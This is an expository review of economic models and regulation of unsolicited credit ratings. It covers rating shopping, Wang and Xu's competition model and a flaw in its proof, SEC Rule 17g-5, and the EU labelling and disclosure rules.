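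Gibert explains the lower ratings by the confidential assessments that agencies sell, for which Moody's has charged €75,000. Because the agency promises not to rate a buyer without a request, a weak borrower that buys an assessment can block publication of its rating. Strong borrowers do not need this protection, because they would receive a high grade anyway.

The veto is worth buying only if the borrower would otherwise face a substantial risk of an unsolicited rating. In a simplified version with illustrative figures, suppose there are 50 strong and 50 weak borrowers, and the agency always gives strong borrowers a high grade. Half of all assessments are favourable, and only the weak borrowers that receive a favourable one go on to request a public rating. The agency mistakenly gives a high grade to 40% of all weak borrowers, and to 60% of weak borrowers with a favourable assessment.

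| | High risk of an unsolicited rating (60%) | Low risk (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Do weak borrowers buy a veto? | Yes | No |
| Unsolicited ratings that are high | 30 of 30 | 14 of 20 |
| Solicited ratings that are high | 35 of 45 | 40 of 40 |
| Weak borrowers among high unsolicited ratings | 0 of 30 | 4 of 14 |
| Weak borrowers among high solicited ratings | 15 of 35 | 0 of 40 |

When the risk is high, weak borrowers leave the pool that the agency might rate uninvited, so only strong ones receive unsolicited ratings, as happens among governments. When the risk is low, weak borrowers stay in the pool, and unsolicited ratings are lower on average, as they are for banks. The agency reports honestly in both cases.

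The model shows that selection can produce a reversed gap, but it is less certain that the veto caused the one among governments. Nobody outside the agencies can see which governments bought confidential assessments. In Gibert's S&P data, 15% of ratings of financial firms were unsolicited, compared with only 1.8% of ratings of public bodies, although her explanation implies that the risk should be greater among governments. The European figures for 2012 fit her explanation better. Strong governments may instead have declined to pay because they had little to gain, while weaker ones paid because they needed to win over foreign lenders. This simpler explanation would produce the same gap without any confidential assessments.

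Gibert's model also predicts that investors should charge less interest on a high unsolicited rating than on a high solicited one, because some of the borrowers that paid for their rating are weak. Governments with unsolicited Moody's ratings paid less interest than others with the same grade, but her estimates of the difference range from about 0.4 percentage points, which could be chance, to 1.1 points when she also allows for economic conditions and lasting differences between countries. An earlier version of her work gave an estimate of 3.8 points, which is more than the 2.4% that governments with the top solicited grade paid in total. Large, rich countries can also borrow cheaply because their bonds are easy to trade, whether or not their ratings are solicited.

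The last two rows of the table also make the default test harder to interpret. Even with an honest agency, borrowers with the same grade can default at different rates if the agency reports only its own findings and leaves investors to interpret the lack of a request. Zhao and colleagues assume instead that the agency factors the lack of a request into the grade, so borrowers with solicited and unsolicited ratings of the same grade should default at the same rate. Gibert therefore points out that a difference in default rates does not prove bias.

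Her model still does not explain the default rates of banks. When unsolicited ratings are lower on average in the model, some weak borrowers receive high ones, so issuers with high unsolicited ratings should default more often than paying issuers with the same grade. Bannier and her co-authors found that banks with unsolicited ratings defaulted less often. Caution, flattery and punishment can each produce both lower grades and fewer defaults, but caution is the most likely of the three for banks, given Van Roy's evidence.

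## Models of unsolicited ratings as a check on rating shopping

An issuer that pays for its ratings can ask several agencies for confidential assessments and then pay to publish only the most favourable, a practice called rating shopping. Published ratings are then too high on average, even if every agency is honest. Some economists see unsolicited ratings as a remedy because an issuer cannot suppress a grade that an agency publishes without its consent. Their models show that publishing every grade would remove the selection bias. The models explain less convincingly why an agency would do the extra work, or why it would be harsh on an issuer it hopes to have as a customer.

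### How choosing the best rating inflates it

Suppose each agency's assessment is equally likely to be one notch too high or one notch too low. A single assessment is then right on average. An issuer that obtains two and publishes the better one gets a rating that is too low only when both agencies err downward, which happens a quarter of the time. The other three-quarters of the time, the published rating is one notch too high, so on average it is half a notch too high.

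Real errors vary in size. If they are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one notch, the better of two assessments is on average 1/√π, or about 0.56, notches too high. The best of three is about 0.85 notches too high and the best of ten about 1.5. The bias is proportional to the standard deviation, so if that is a fifth of a notch, the better of two is only about 0.11 notches too high. The bias is also smaller when agencies tend to make the same mistakes, because a second opinion then differs little from the first.

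If every agency publishes its assessment whether or not the issuer pays, this selection disappears. The average of two published ratings is unbiased and has a standard error of 0.71 notches, compared with one notch for a single rating. Investors who know they see only the better of two ratings could subtract 0.56 notches to remove the bias. But their estimate would still have a standard error of 0.83 notches, because they can't recover the information in the hidden rating.

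### Investors who allow for shopping and investors who don't

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*, modelled issuers that see several honest ratings, disclose the most favourable and then auction the asset. Investors in the model do not fully allow for this selection, so they overpay. Issuers gain little from shopping when assets are simple, because the ratings nearly agree, but ratings of complex assets differ enough to make it worthwhile. On this theory, shopping should be a bigger problem for securities backed by thousands of mortgages than for an ordinary company's bonds.

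*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) allows for the possibility that agencies may also be dishonest. Some investors take ratings at face value, and an agency weighs the fee for an inflated rating against the expected damage to its reputation. Agencies inflate more when there are more trusting investors or when the damage is likely to be small. Bolton and colleagues expect both conditions in booms. Two agencies can also serve investors worse than one, because the issuer can shop between them. Unsolicited ratings would be a weaker remedy here than in Skreta and Veldkamp's model, because they would stop issuers from hiding bad ratings but agencies would still want to inflate the ratings of issuers that pay them.

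Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, assume instead that agencies are honest and investors are fully rational. In their model, if investors can see which agencies an issuer has approached, they assume that any rating it withholds is bad. Issuers therefore always disclose good ratings and gain nothing by hiding bad ones. If investors can't see which agencies were approached, they don't know whether a missing rating was bad or never existed, and the issuer can profit from that uncertainty.

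An illustrative version has 100 projects, each costing $100. Forty are good and will pay $200, and the other sixty are bad and will pay nothing. Issuers don't know whether their project is good, and each agency judges this correctly 80% of the time. All the issuers buy a first rating, and 44 get a high one. Half of these 44 then buy a second rating and hide it if it is low.

| Ratings the issuer has obtained | Expected value of the project | Price investors pay |
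|---|---|---|
| One, high | $145 | $128 |
| Two, both high | $183 | $183 |
| Two, one high and one low (hidden) | $80 | $128 |

Investors who see one high rating can't tell whether the issuer is in the first row or the third, so they pay $128, which is correct on average. But issuers in the third row still spend $100 on projects worth $80. Shopping also wastes money on ratings. After a high first rating, a second one adds about $7 per project on average by improving investment decisions, but an issuer would pay up to $35 for it in the hope of showing investors two high ratings.

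Evidence from corporate bonds suggests that investors allow for rating shopping. Kronlund (2019), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, estimated how generously each agency tended to rate each firm. New bonds were more likely to carry ratings from the agencies that favoured the firm, especially when the bond had only one rating, and issuers often delayed less favourable ratings until after the sale. Bonds with inflated ratings were more likely to default, but investors demanded higher yields on them. This fits Sangiorgi and Spatt's model better than one in which investors take ratings at face value. Buyers of more complex securities may have been less careful.

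### Disclosure as a cheaper remedy

If hidden contacts cause the problem, regulators could make issuers reveal them. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, this is enough to end shopping, and only the cheaper agency needs to produce a rating. Having every agency publish would give investors at least as much information, but the second ratings may cost more than they are worth. Bolton and colleagues favour a similar rule that would require issuers to pay before they learn the rating and make disclosure of every rating mandatory. According to Sangiorgi and Spatt, paying in advance alone reduces the incentive to shop but does not remove it.

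The SEC proposed in 2009 that issuers disclose the preliminary ratings they had obtained, but never adopted the proposal. Such a rule would be hard to enforce because issuers and agencies have some discretion over what counts as a rating and what is only an informal assessment, as Sangiorgi and Spatt acknowledge. Unsolicited ratings avoid this difficulty, since an agency can publish one whether or not the issuer approached it.

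### Wang and Xu's model of competing agencies

Wang and Xu (2015), in *Race to the Top*, argue that more competition makes ratings less honest when issuers choose which rating to publish, but more honest when agencies can publish without being chosen.

In their model, one issuer asks several agencies to assess a security. Each agency pays a cost c to form its own imperfect estimate of the return, and all the estimates are equally precise. The issuer pays each agency a small information fee, λ, for an indicative rating, which the agency can set above its estimate. The agency with the highest rating also receives a publication fee, χ. Publishing an inaccurate rating damages an agency's reputation, and the damage grows with the size of the error. Investors know that the issuer picks the highest rating, but not how many agencies competed or what it paid them. The issuer and agencies play the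 game only once.

Let P be an agency's chance of having the highest rating, and let d be the damage to its reputation from exaggerating. If only the chosen rating appears, the agency's expected profit is

P × (χ − d) + λ − c.

If all the agencies publish, it is

P × χ − d + λ − c.

In the first case, an agency suffers the damage only if it wins the fee. In the second, it suffers the damage whether or not it wins the fee, and its chance of winning falls as more agencies compete.

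Suppose, for example, that the publication fee is 100 and exaggerating by one notch causes damage of 25. All agencies make independent errors with a standard deviation of one notch, and all but one report honestly. The table shows the remaining agency's expected earnings, excluding the information fee and the cost of the assessment.

| | Two agencies | Ten agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being chosen if honest | 50% | 10% |
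| Chance of being chosen after adding a notch | 76% | 34% |
| Expected gain if honest | 50 | 10 |
| Expected gain from adding a notch, only the chosen rating published | 57 | 26 |
| Expected gain from adding a notch, all ratings published | 51 | 9 |

When only the chosen rating appears, exaggeration raises the agency's expected gain by 7 if there are two agencies and by 16 if there are ten. When all the ratings appear, exaggeration raises the expected gain by 1 with two agencies and lowers it by 1 with ten.

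Wang and Xu find that, if the publication fee is fixed, exaggeration in the solicited system keeps growing as agencies join, approaching the level at which the damage to the winner's reputation offsets the whole fee. But the fee may shrink as agencies join, because the issuer in the model has a set budget, and paying information fees to more agencies leaves less for the winner.

A single agency, by contrast, always rates honestly because it is certain to receive the publication fee. This result depends on the issuer publishing whatever its only agency reports. In the model of Fulghieri and colleagues, a firm can refuse to buy a low rating, and a single agency inflates its ratings.

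### A flaw in the proof

Wang and Xu claim that when all ratings appear, exaggeration falls with every agency that joins. But in the table's example, adding a notch with five agencies raises the expected gain from 20 to about 24, a larger increase than with two agencies.

The proof also seems to contain a mistake. It gives the exaggerated rating as χF^(n−1), where n is the number of agencies and F is the chance that any one competitor has a lower estimate. This formula leaves out the security's value. If securities return zero on average, an agency that expects a return of −1.5 would publish a rating of about zero, which would damage its reputation with almost no chance of winning the fee, so it would do better to be honest. The mistake appears to come from solving an equation without the constant that should tie the rating to the agency's own estimate.

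A weaker version of the result holds without the formula. An agency can always be honest, so it will never accept more damage from exaggerating than its chance of winning multiplied by the fee. The agencies' chances of winning add up to one, so the total damage they accept is no more than one publication fee. With a fee of 100 and damage of 25 a notch, the agencies together can exaggerate by at most four notches, which is an average of two notches each with two agencies and 0.4 with ten. The average rating must therefore get closer to the truth as the number of agencies becomes large, although the highest rating can still be well above it.

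Wang and Xu also find that sufficiently risk-averse investors do better when all ratings appear, because they learn more from several ratings than from one. This part of the argument does not depend on the faulty formula as long as investors can work out how much each agency has inflated its rating.

### Who would pay for the extra ratings

In Wang and Xu's model, the issuer has asked every agency for an assessment and paid it an information fee. The ratings are unsolicited only in the sense that the agency itself decides to publish them. An agency that had never been approached would have to bear the whole cost itself.

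Even an agency that has already done the work gains nothing in the model by publishing its rating after the issuer has chosen another agency. It receives no further fee and risks damage if the rating proves wrong. Wang and Xu therefore have to assume that it publishes anyway. The agencies' promise not to issue unsolicited ratings of buyers of confidential assessments contradicts this assumption.

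An agency might still publish an unsolicited rating for publicity, as in Gibert's model, or for reputation, as in Fulghieri and colleagues' model. These motives are stronger for ratings of large, well-known issuers than for ratings of obscure mortgage securities, where issuers may be most tempted to shop for ratings.

Investors could pay instead, though they are hard to charge. Another drawback, which Sangiorgi and Spatt note in their 2017 survey, is that an agency that sells to investors wants market prices to reveal as little as possible, because its information is worth less once prices reflect it.

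A public body could also pay for ratings. In a third version of Wang and Xu's model, an outside party pays every agency a fixed amount, so no agency gains by exaggerating and all of them report honestly. Wang and Xu cite the Risk Management Institute at the National University of Singapore, which covered 25,000 companies in 14 economies, as an example of ratings offered as a public good. The example shows that such ratings can be funded on a large scale, but not that they are good enough to expose an inflated one.

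### Whether an outsider is accurate enough

A hired agency usually has better data than an outsider using public information. If the hired agency's errors have a standard deviation of one notch and the outsider's have a standard deviation of two, investors weighting the ratings by accuracy should give the outsider's a weight of one-fifth. When the issuer publishes the higher of two paid ratings, that rating is 0.56 notches too high on average, and adding the outsider's rating reduces the bias only to 0.45 notches.

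The outsider is more useful for judging many securities together. Across 100 securities, its errors would largely cancel out, and the average gap between its ratings and the published ones would have a standard error of about 0.2 notches. Investors could then detect a persistent bias of 0.56 notches even though the outsider was often wrong about individual securities. Moody's was ahead of S&P nearly as often on its unsolicited ratings as on its solicited ones, which is also mildly reassuring.

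But the errors will not cancel out if the outsider is systematically cautious, as agencies seem to have been with banks. Investors might then mistake its caution for evidence that the paid ratings were inflated. Agencies may also make the same mistakes. Sangiorgi and Spatt warn that common methods can spread an error across the whole market. If the outsider made the same wrong assumption about house prices as the hired agency, its rating would not expose the error. SEC Rule 17g-5 is meant to reduce the outsider's disadvantage by giving it access to the hired agency's data, but better data would not correct a shared assumption.

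### Whether an agency seeking work will be harsh

Issuers can punish strict agencies by hiring other agencies. Sangiorgi and Spatt cite a 2007 press report that Moody's share of ratings on commercial mortgage deals fell from 75% to 25% after it raised its standards. An agency that hopes to win an issuer's next deal therefore has a reason to soften an unsolicited rating or publish nothing. Wang and Xu's model cannot capture this incentive because it doesn't include future deals.

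The best reply is that a harsh grade earns investors' trust, as in the model of Fulghieri and colleagues. But their model has only one agency, so an issuer that dislikes its standards cannot hire a more lenient competitor. With several agencies, a harsh grade can both impress investors and drive away issuers. Sangiorgi and Spatt describe this as an incentive to appear tough to investors and lenient to issuers. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much investors insist on ratings from agencies they trust.

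An agency seeking work can also rate an issuer too harshly to frighten it into paying. Requiring agencies to publish would not remove either temptation, since both affect the rating itself. A dishonest rating would be easier to spot if several agencies published, unless they were all seeking work from the same issuer.

Agencies have seldom taken on this role voluntarily. Neumann (2012), whom Sangiorgi and Spatt cite, noted that it was unusual for an agency to publish a detailed report on a deal it did not end up rating. This could be because agencies feared losing customers or because of the cost of the work.

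## SEC Rule 17g-5 and the ratings it was meant to produce

Since June 2010, a bank that hires an agency to rate mortgage bonds it sells in the United States has had to give rival agencies the same data. The SEC imposed this duty through Rule 17g-5, hoping that rivals would publish unsolicited ratings and expose any paid rating that was too generous. Rivals seem to have published few such ratings, and a trade group says they rarely even ask for the data. The rule lets agencies check a competitor's rating but provides no payment for doing so, and the agencies best placed to check want work from the same banks.

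### Why rivals needed the seller's data

A structured finance product pays investors from a pool of loans or other assets. The seller usually divides the product into classes. The lowest class takes the first losses, and the highest loses money only once the classes below it have nothing left. A rating agency therefore has to estimate how much the pool will lose and which classes will bear the loss.

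Unlike an ordinary company, which publishes accounts and has a record of paying its debts, a new pool has no such record, and a summary of its loans can hide the risk. Suppose two pools each contain $200 million of mortgages, and the average loan in both is 80% of the value of the home. In the first pool every loan is at 80%, while in the second half the money is in loans at 60% and half in loans at 100%. An agency that knew only the average would give both pools the same grade. House prices then fall by a fifth, and half of each kind of loan defaults. Ignoring the cost of selling the homes, the first pool loses nothing, because each home is still worth as much as its loan. The second pool loses $10 million, a fifth of the $50 million that defaulted in its riskier half. If its lowest class is $8 million, that class loses everything and the next one loses $2 million.

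The SEC first proposed to widen access to this kind of data in June 2008, during the credit crisis. It said it wanted to increase competition by giving new agencies the information they needed to rate these products. Many commenters doubted that the proposal would work, so the SEC issued a revised version in February 2009. The SEC (2009) adopted the final rule that November, with a compliance date of 2 June 2010.

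The rule was also meant to protect the hired agency from pressure. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission*, from 2024, argues that a seller will find it harder to extract an inflated rating if a rival's lower rating might expose it. Wang and Xu's model relies on a similar check, but the agencies in their model always publish, whereas Rule 17g-5 allows rivals to publish nothing about a particular deal.

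### How a rival gets the data

Suppose a bank hires Moody's to rate a new mortgage deal, and a smaller agency, Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), wants to check the rating. Under Rule 17g-5, KBRA can get the data on the deal because it is a Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organization (NRSRO), an agency registered with the SEC. The rule gives no such right to investors, academics or unregistered analysts.

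KBRA first sends the SEC a certification under paragraph (e) of the rule, which it must renew for each year in which it wants access. In the certification, KBRA promises to use the data only to determine or monitor credit ratings, and to keep the data confidential. If it opens the data on ten or more securities in a year, it must also rate at least 10% of them and maintain those ratings. When it renews, it must report how many securities it opened data on and how many it rated in the last year it used the program.

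KBRA then gives Moody's a copy of the certification. In return, Moody's must give KBRA free and unlimited access to a password-protected website listing every structured product that Moody's is rating for the first time. The list is in date order, according to the SEC's *Amendments to Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2019). Each entry includes the issuer, the type of product, the date Moody's began work, and the address of a second website, which the bank runs.

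The bank keeps the data on its website. Before Moody's can issue a rating, it must get the bank's written promise to post all the information the bank provides for the rating at the same time as Moody's receives it. The promise also covers information that Moody's later uses to monitor the deal. The bank may therefore have to write down things it would otherwise have told Moody's by telephone.

KBRA can now rate the deal. It doesn't have to make the rating public, because the SEC also changed its disclosure rules to let sellers share confidential information with agencies that publish only for subscribers. A lower rating that only subscribers see would put less pressure on Moody's than one that every investor could see.

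The SEC says the certification helps keep out agencies that do not intend to rate anything. Without it, an agency could use the websites just to study its competitors' business. But the 10% minimum also makes it expensive to look for bad ratings. Suppose one deal in fifty has a badly inflated grade. If each deal counts as one security, an agency that opened all fifty to find it would have to rate at least five. Four of those ratings would probably agree with the hired agency's, and each would cost about as much to produce as the one that attracted attention.

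### The exemption for foreign deals

The rule does not apply if the issuer is outside the United States and the hired agency has a reasonable basis to conclude that all sales by the issuer, sponsor or underwriter will take place abroad. A foreign bank that offers part of a deal to American investors must still post its data. An agency can usually rely on the seller's assurance about where it will sell, but should reconsider if it learns of sales in the United States.

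The SEC first granted this exemption in May 2010, before agencies had to comply with the rule, then extended it several times and made it permanent in 2019. Foreign regulators and market participants had warned that the rule could disrupt local markets and conflict with local law. For example, if a country's privacy law stopped a seller from posting some of its data, the seller could not honestly promise to post everything it gave the agency.

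The permanent exemption therefore changed little, since the rule had never applied to these deals. It also can't explain a shortage of unsolicited ratings for American deals. The SEC estimated that 284 deals a year would qualify for the exemption in 2019 and 425 in 2024, when about 1,480 American deals a year remained subject to the rule.

### How often rivals use it

The certifications would show how many securities each agency accessed information about and how many it rated, but the SEC does not publish them. The SEC's 2019 release and 2024 statement give no count of the deals whose information rivals accessed or the unsolicited ratings they published.

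In its 2024 statement, the SEC assumed that six agencies certify each year, down from nine in the previous estimate. Six is the number of agencies registered to rate asset-backed securities, and the SEC used it to estimate paperwork, not to report how many agencies actually certify. The SEC also estimates that the rule creates more work each year for sellers and hired agencies than for rivals.

| Task | Hours | Cost |
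|---|---|---|
| Sellers update data on existing deals | 55,500 | $11,710,500 |
| Hired agencies list new deals | 2,960 | $885,040 |
| Sellers post data on new deals | 1,480 | $312,280 |
| Sellers post reports from firms that check the loans | 247 | $91,884 |
| Agencies and sellers establish that foreign deals are exempt | 1,700 (agencies only) | $1,122,000 |
| Rivals certify | 12 | $4,464 |
| Total | 61,899 | $14,126,168 |

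The best evidence of actual use is a 2018 comment letter in which the Structured Finance Industry Group and its Australian counterpart told the SEC that the rule had been ineffective. The Group cited long-standing discussions among its issuer members, who said that very few rival rating agencies had asked for access to their websites. Issuers bear most of the cost of the rule, so they have a reason to call it useless, but they also run the websites and should know who asks to use them. The SEC did not dispute the claim, and acknowledged that the rule could bring the benefits of extra ratings only if rival agencies used the data to issue them.

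Heavy use of the rule would be easy to notice. The SEC estimates that sellers hire about two of the six agencies for each deal, which leaves four that could rate it unsolicited. With 1,480 deals a year, agencies would have 5,920 chances to access the information on a deal they were not hired to rate. If they used every chance, the 10% minimum would require about 590 unsolicited ratings a year, again counting each deal as one security. The issuers' account suggests that the actual number is far smaller, although a few requests for access could still have produced some ratings.

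### Why agencies may have stayed away

The most obvious obstacle is that nobody pays for the rating. The agency must also maintain it, which can mean years of unpaid monitoring. The SEC assumes there are 6.25 existing deals for every new one each year. At that ratio, an agency that took on ten new deals a year without a fee would eventually be monitoring more than sixty. It would have to expect a large gain in publicity or reputation to justify the unpaid work.

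An agency that issued a harsh unsolicited rating could also lose future work. All seven agencies registered for asset-backed securities in 2019 competed for sellers' business. Egan-Jones, whose customers are investors, had less reason to fear offending sellers, but it was not registered for these products.

In commercial mortgage deals, the agencies that could issue unsolicited ratings were also competing for work from the sellers. Sellers completed 57 American conduit deals, which pool commercial mortgages made on standard terms, in 2016. The SEC (2017) reports that Moody's rated all 57, Fitch 54, KBRA 35, DBRS 17, Morningstar 8 and S&P 5. Most of these ratings were probably paid for, since sellers normally hire several agencies for such deals. That left 166 chances for one of the six agencies to rate a deal it had not already rated, and 52 of them were S&P's. But S&P also had the most business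 to win from the sellers it would have been criticising. Moody's had no chance to issue an unsolicited rating as an outsider because it already rated every deal.

An agency that wasn't hired might reveal its interest in a deal just by opening the data, because it has to show its certification to both the hired agency and the seller. They then know who could be checking the rating. If the agency looks at the deal and publishes nothing, the seller may suspect that it found a problem or was looking for business.

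The data may be another obstacle, though the evidence for this is weaker. Sellers must post it at the same time as they give it to the hired agency, so rivals should get it on time unless a seller breaks that promise. But a complicated deal can generate many exchanges between the seller and the hired agency, and a rival has to work through them all. The rule also gives the rival no right to question the seller. If its method depends on a figure the hired agency never requested, it may have to guess.

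Some investors may also have no use for the extra rating. Many investment guidelines list the agencies whose ratings count, usually the larger ones. An investor whose guidelines listed only Moody's and S&P could not buy a bond based on an unsolicited KBRA rating, even an accurate one. The SEC noted in 2017 that investors were starting to accept more agencies, so this obstacle may be shrinking.

None of these sources tests how much each obstacle matters. The lack of a fee is probably the most important, because it would discourage an agency even if the data were perfect and sellers never retaliated.

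### Other benefits of the rule

A rule like this could work without producing many ratings. Hired agencies that feared being exposed by a rival's lower rating might become stricter before one was published, just as the threat in Fulghieri and colleagues' model works without the agency carrying it out. But a hired agency can see which rivals have asked for access, and if few have, it has little reason to fear exposure.

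The foreign exemption may allow a test of whether the rule made agencies stricter. If the rule did, ratings of American deals should have become more reliable after June 2010, compared with ratings of exempt foreign deals. The Dodd-Frank Act, a broad reform of American financial regulation, would complicate the comparison because it became law only weeks later.

The SEC originally hoped that equal access to data would help smaller agencies compete. KBRA's share of the American market for rating asset-backed securities other than mortgages rose from 10.1% in 2015 to 17.3% in 2016. However, smaller agencies did especially well with newer kinds of assets, which the larger ones often did not rate. In the year to June 2017, for example, KBRA rated every deal backed by consumer loans from online lending platforms. An agency hired by the seller gets the data anyway, so the rule can't explain much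 of this growth. Not every small agency gained, either. Morningstar's share of commercial mortgage deals fell from 43.7% in 2015 to 10.2% in the first half of 2017.

More competition might not have made ratings more accurate in any case. Two commenters raised this concern in 2009, and the SEC's 2019 release cites Becker and Milbourn (2011) as evidence that competition can weaken an agency's incentive to be accurate if it leaves the agency with less to lose from a damaged reputation.

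Agencies have also criticised their competitors' ratings without publishing grades of their own. *SEC Issues Annual Staff Reports on Credit Rating Agencies* reports that the SEC's 2013 annual report said such commentary was making the market more transparent. Commentary takes less work than a rating because an agency can point out one doubtful assumption without analysing the whole deal or monitoring it for years. But investors get no second grade to compare with the paid one, and researchers can't easily check the criticism against later defaults.

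Rule 17g-5 also probably did little to produce the commentary. An agency may open a seller's data only to determine or monitor ratings, so an agency that wants only to comment has to work from other sources. An agency that opens the data to rate a deal must still keep confidential details out of anything it publishes.

### Proposals to change or scrap the rule

Congress had already asked for a study of stronger measures in the Dodd-Frank Act. SEC staff wrote the resulting *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012), and the Commission took no position on it. According to the law firm Orrick, the staff considered a system for assigning agencies to deals, changes to the Rule 17g-5 program, and other ways of paying agencies. They recommended a roundtable to discuss all three.

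Changes to the program, such as lowering the 10% minimum, could make checking cheaper, but an agency would still have to work without a fee. Assigning agencies to sellers would address the conflict of interest more directly. If a seller could not choose its agency, the agency would have less reason to inflate the seller's ratings, and there would be less need for another agency to volunteer a rating that exposes the inflation.

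When the SEC made the foreign exemption permanent in August 2019, it directed its staff to evaluate how well the rule worked for the deals it still covered. At a later industry conference, the SEC's director of credit ratings hinted that the agency might reassess the rule, according to GlobalCapital's *SEC ratings watchdog floats reassessing rule 17g-5*. The SEC's list of *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*, which runs to April 2026, includes no separate evaluation of the rule.

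In November 2025 the Mortgage Bankers Association, the CRE Finance Council and the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association asked the SEC to rescind disclosure requirements connected with unsolicited ratings (Ivey 2025, *SEC Asked to Rescind Disclosures for Unsolicited Ratings*). The three trade groups said the requirements had harmed the market for commercial mortgage securities. The request was probably aimed at Rule 17g-5, which requires sellers to disclose data to make unsolicited ratings possible.

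The direct cost of the rule is a weak argument for repeal. The SEC's 2024 estimate, excluding work on exempt foreign deals, comes to about $8,800 for each new American deal. The average asset-backed deal in 2016 was worth about $560 million, so the cost is less than 0.002% of the amount borrowed. The estimate may be too low, since it does not include outside lawyers' fees or the cost of delays to a sale. Still, even a small cost is wasted if nobody uses the data, and the SEC could find out whether anyone does by adding up the figures in the certifications it already holds.

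## Labelling rules in the IOSCO code and EU law

Since 2009, European law has required rating agencies to label unsolicited ratings and to state whether the issuer took part and whether the agency saw the issuer's internal documents. Before 2004, agencies seldom disclosed any of this. Investors can use the labels to judge how much an agency knew, but not why it chose a low grade. Labels can also give a strong borrower a new reason to pay for a rating, even when the agency is honest and makes no threats.

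### What an investor can learn from a label

Suppose an agency gives a Baa1 rating to two bus manufacturers that didn't ask to be rated. The first ignores the agency's letters, so the analysts work from its published accounts. The second also objects to being rated, but lets the analysts meet its finance director and read next year's budget. If both companies have just won large orders that they haven't announced, the first company's rating may be too low, while the second's already reflects its new order. If both ratings were labelled only "unsolicited", investors could not tell which one was based on private information from the company.

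A label based only on participation, like the "non-participants" category that Moody's planned in 2004, has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't appear when an issuer cooperated for fear of a worse grade.

### From silence to a voluntary code

Moody's began to identify unsolicited ratings publicly in October 2004, when S&P was also changing its policy. Fitch objected that a duty to disclose would interfere with its editorial process. This is not very convincing, since a newspaper can report that a company declined to comment without changing anything else in the story. The objection is stronger against a rule that changes how the grade itself looks, as the EU's later rule did.

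In December 2004 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of market regulators, published its *Code of Conduct Fundamentals for Credit Rating Agencies*. IOSCO asked agencies to identify ratings that the issuer had not requested, to disclose whether the issuer had taken part in the rating process, and to publish their policies on unsolicited ratings. It intended the code for all rating agencies, including those that issuers do not pay.

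According to Private Banker International, the code was voluntary, and few countries then had laws on rating agencies. Two months later Richard Shelby, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, complained that agencies typically did not identify the information behind a rating. He added that the SEC did not supervise agencies once it had recognised them.

IOSCO revised the code in May 2008, and its board revised it again in March 2015. StrategicRisk's *14 out of 21 credit rating agencies worldwide failed to implement an international code of practice* reports that only seven of the 21 agencies IOSCO reviewed had adopted the 2008 changes. IOSCO offered some excuses for the rest, including that the changes concerned structured products, which some agencies did not rate. The figure is therefore weak evidence about labelling, but it does show how easily an agency could ignore a voluntary code.

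### Article 10(5) of the EU regulation

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009* (2009) made labelling compulsory for agencies registered in the EU. It defines an unsolicited rating as one assigned "other than upon request", so neither payment nor cooperation changes its status. Article 10(4) requires agencies to publish their policies on unsolicited ratings. Article 10(5) originally required an agency to identify each unsolicited rating and state prominently whether the issuer had taken part and whether the agency had seen the issuer's accounts and other internal documents.

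The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 462/2013* (2013) tightened the labelling rules. An agency must also disclose whether it had access to the issuer's management and use a "clearly distinguishable different colour code" for the grade. This wording is still in force.

In *Disclosure and presentation of unsolicited credit ratings* (2023), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which has supervised rating agencies since 2011, explains how to apply the rule. A rating agency first adds an identifier to show that the rating is unsolicited. It then prints the grade in a special colour if the issuer took part or the agency saw internal documents. Both marks go in the press release and on the agency's website, and the agency's published policy must explain the colour.

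| Unsolicited rating | Identifier | Special colour |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer stayed out, and the agency used public accounts | Yes | No |
| Issuer met the analysts but gave them no internal documents | Yes | Yes |
| Issuer gave the analysts internal documents | Yes | Yes |

The colour therefore does not show whether an issuer gave the analysts access to its accounts or only talked to them, so an investor needs a written statement to learn that. Because the colour marks the better-informed ratings, someone who misses the identifier may mistake a grade based only on public accounts for an ordinary paid one. Copying only the grade "Baa1" into a news story or a spreadsheet removes both the colour and the identifier.

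### Rules that limit surprise and guesswork

Other parts of the regulation may protect issuers more than the label does. An agency must tell the issuer its main reasons for a rating or outlook at least a full working day before publishing it, so that the issuer can point out factual errors. This applies whether or not the issuer asked for the rating. The agency must also name its important sources and disclose whether it changed the rating after showing it to the issuer.

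The rules are stricter for ratings of governments, including regional and local authorities. Each December, an agency must publish a calendar for the coming year that sets at most three dates, all Fridays, for unsolicited ratings and outlooks. Solicited ones have no such maximum. The agency must publish ratings outside market hours. It may depart from the calendar only if its other legal duties require it, and it must explain why.

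Rules like these would have made it hard for Moody's to publish its outlook on Jefferson County's debt less than two hours into the bond sale. Moody's said it had learned of the sale only that morning, so it might have claimed an exception, but it would have had to justify the exception publicly. However, such rules may also delay honest warnings.

The regulation also requires an agency to state prominently whether it considers the information about an issuer satisfactory. If poor information raises serious questions about whether the agency can produce a credible rating, it must not publish one, even a low rating chosen as a precaution.

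Finally, an agency must disclose on its website which issuers have asked it for an initial review or a preliminary rating, even if they never buy a final one. Unlike the SEC's similar proposal for issuers, this rule became law, and it should make rating shopping easier to see. It may not cover every confidential assessment, because the regulation exempts private ratings that an agency gives only to the person who ordered them.

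### Enforcement

No agency appears to have paid a public fine for failing to label an unsolicited rating. ESMA's *Sanctions and Enforcement* lists its cases from 2014 to early 2026, and none of the descriptions mentions such a breach. ESMA has fined agencies for related breaches. In 2025 it fined Modefinance €420,000 for using ESMA's name in a way that suggested official approval, which Article 10 forbids in the paragraph after the labelling rule. In 2016 it fined Fitch €1.38 million, partly for giving Slovenia less than the 12 hours' notice of a downgrade that the rules then required.

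The lack of cases could mean that agencies comply, which is plausible because adding a label takes little effort and anyone can see when it is missing. It could also mean that ESMA settles small lapses informally or does not look for them.

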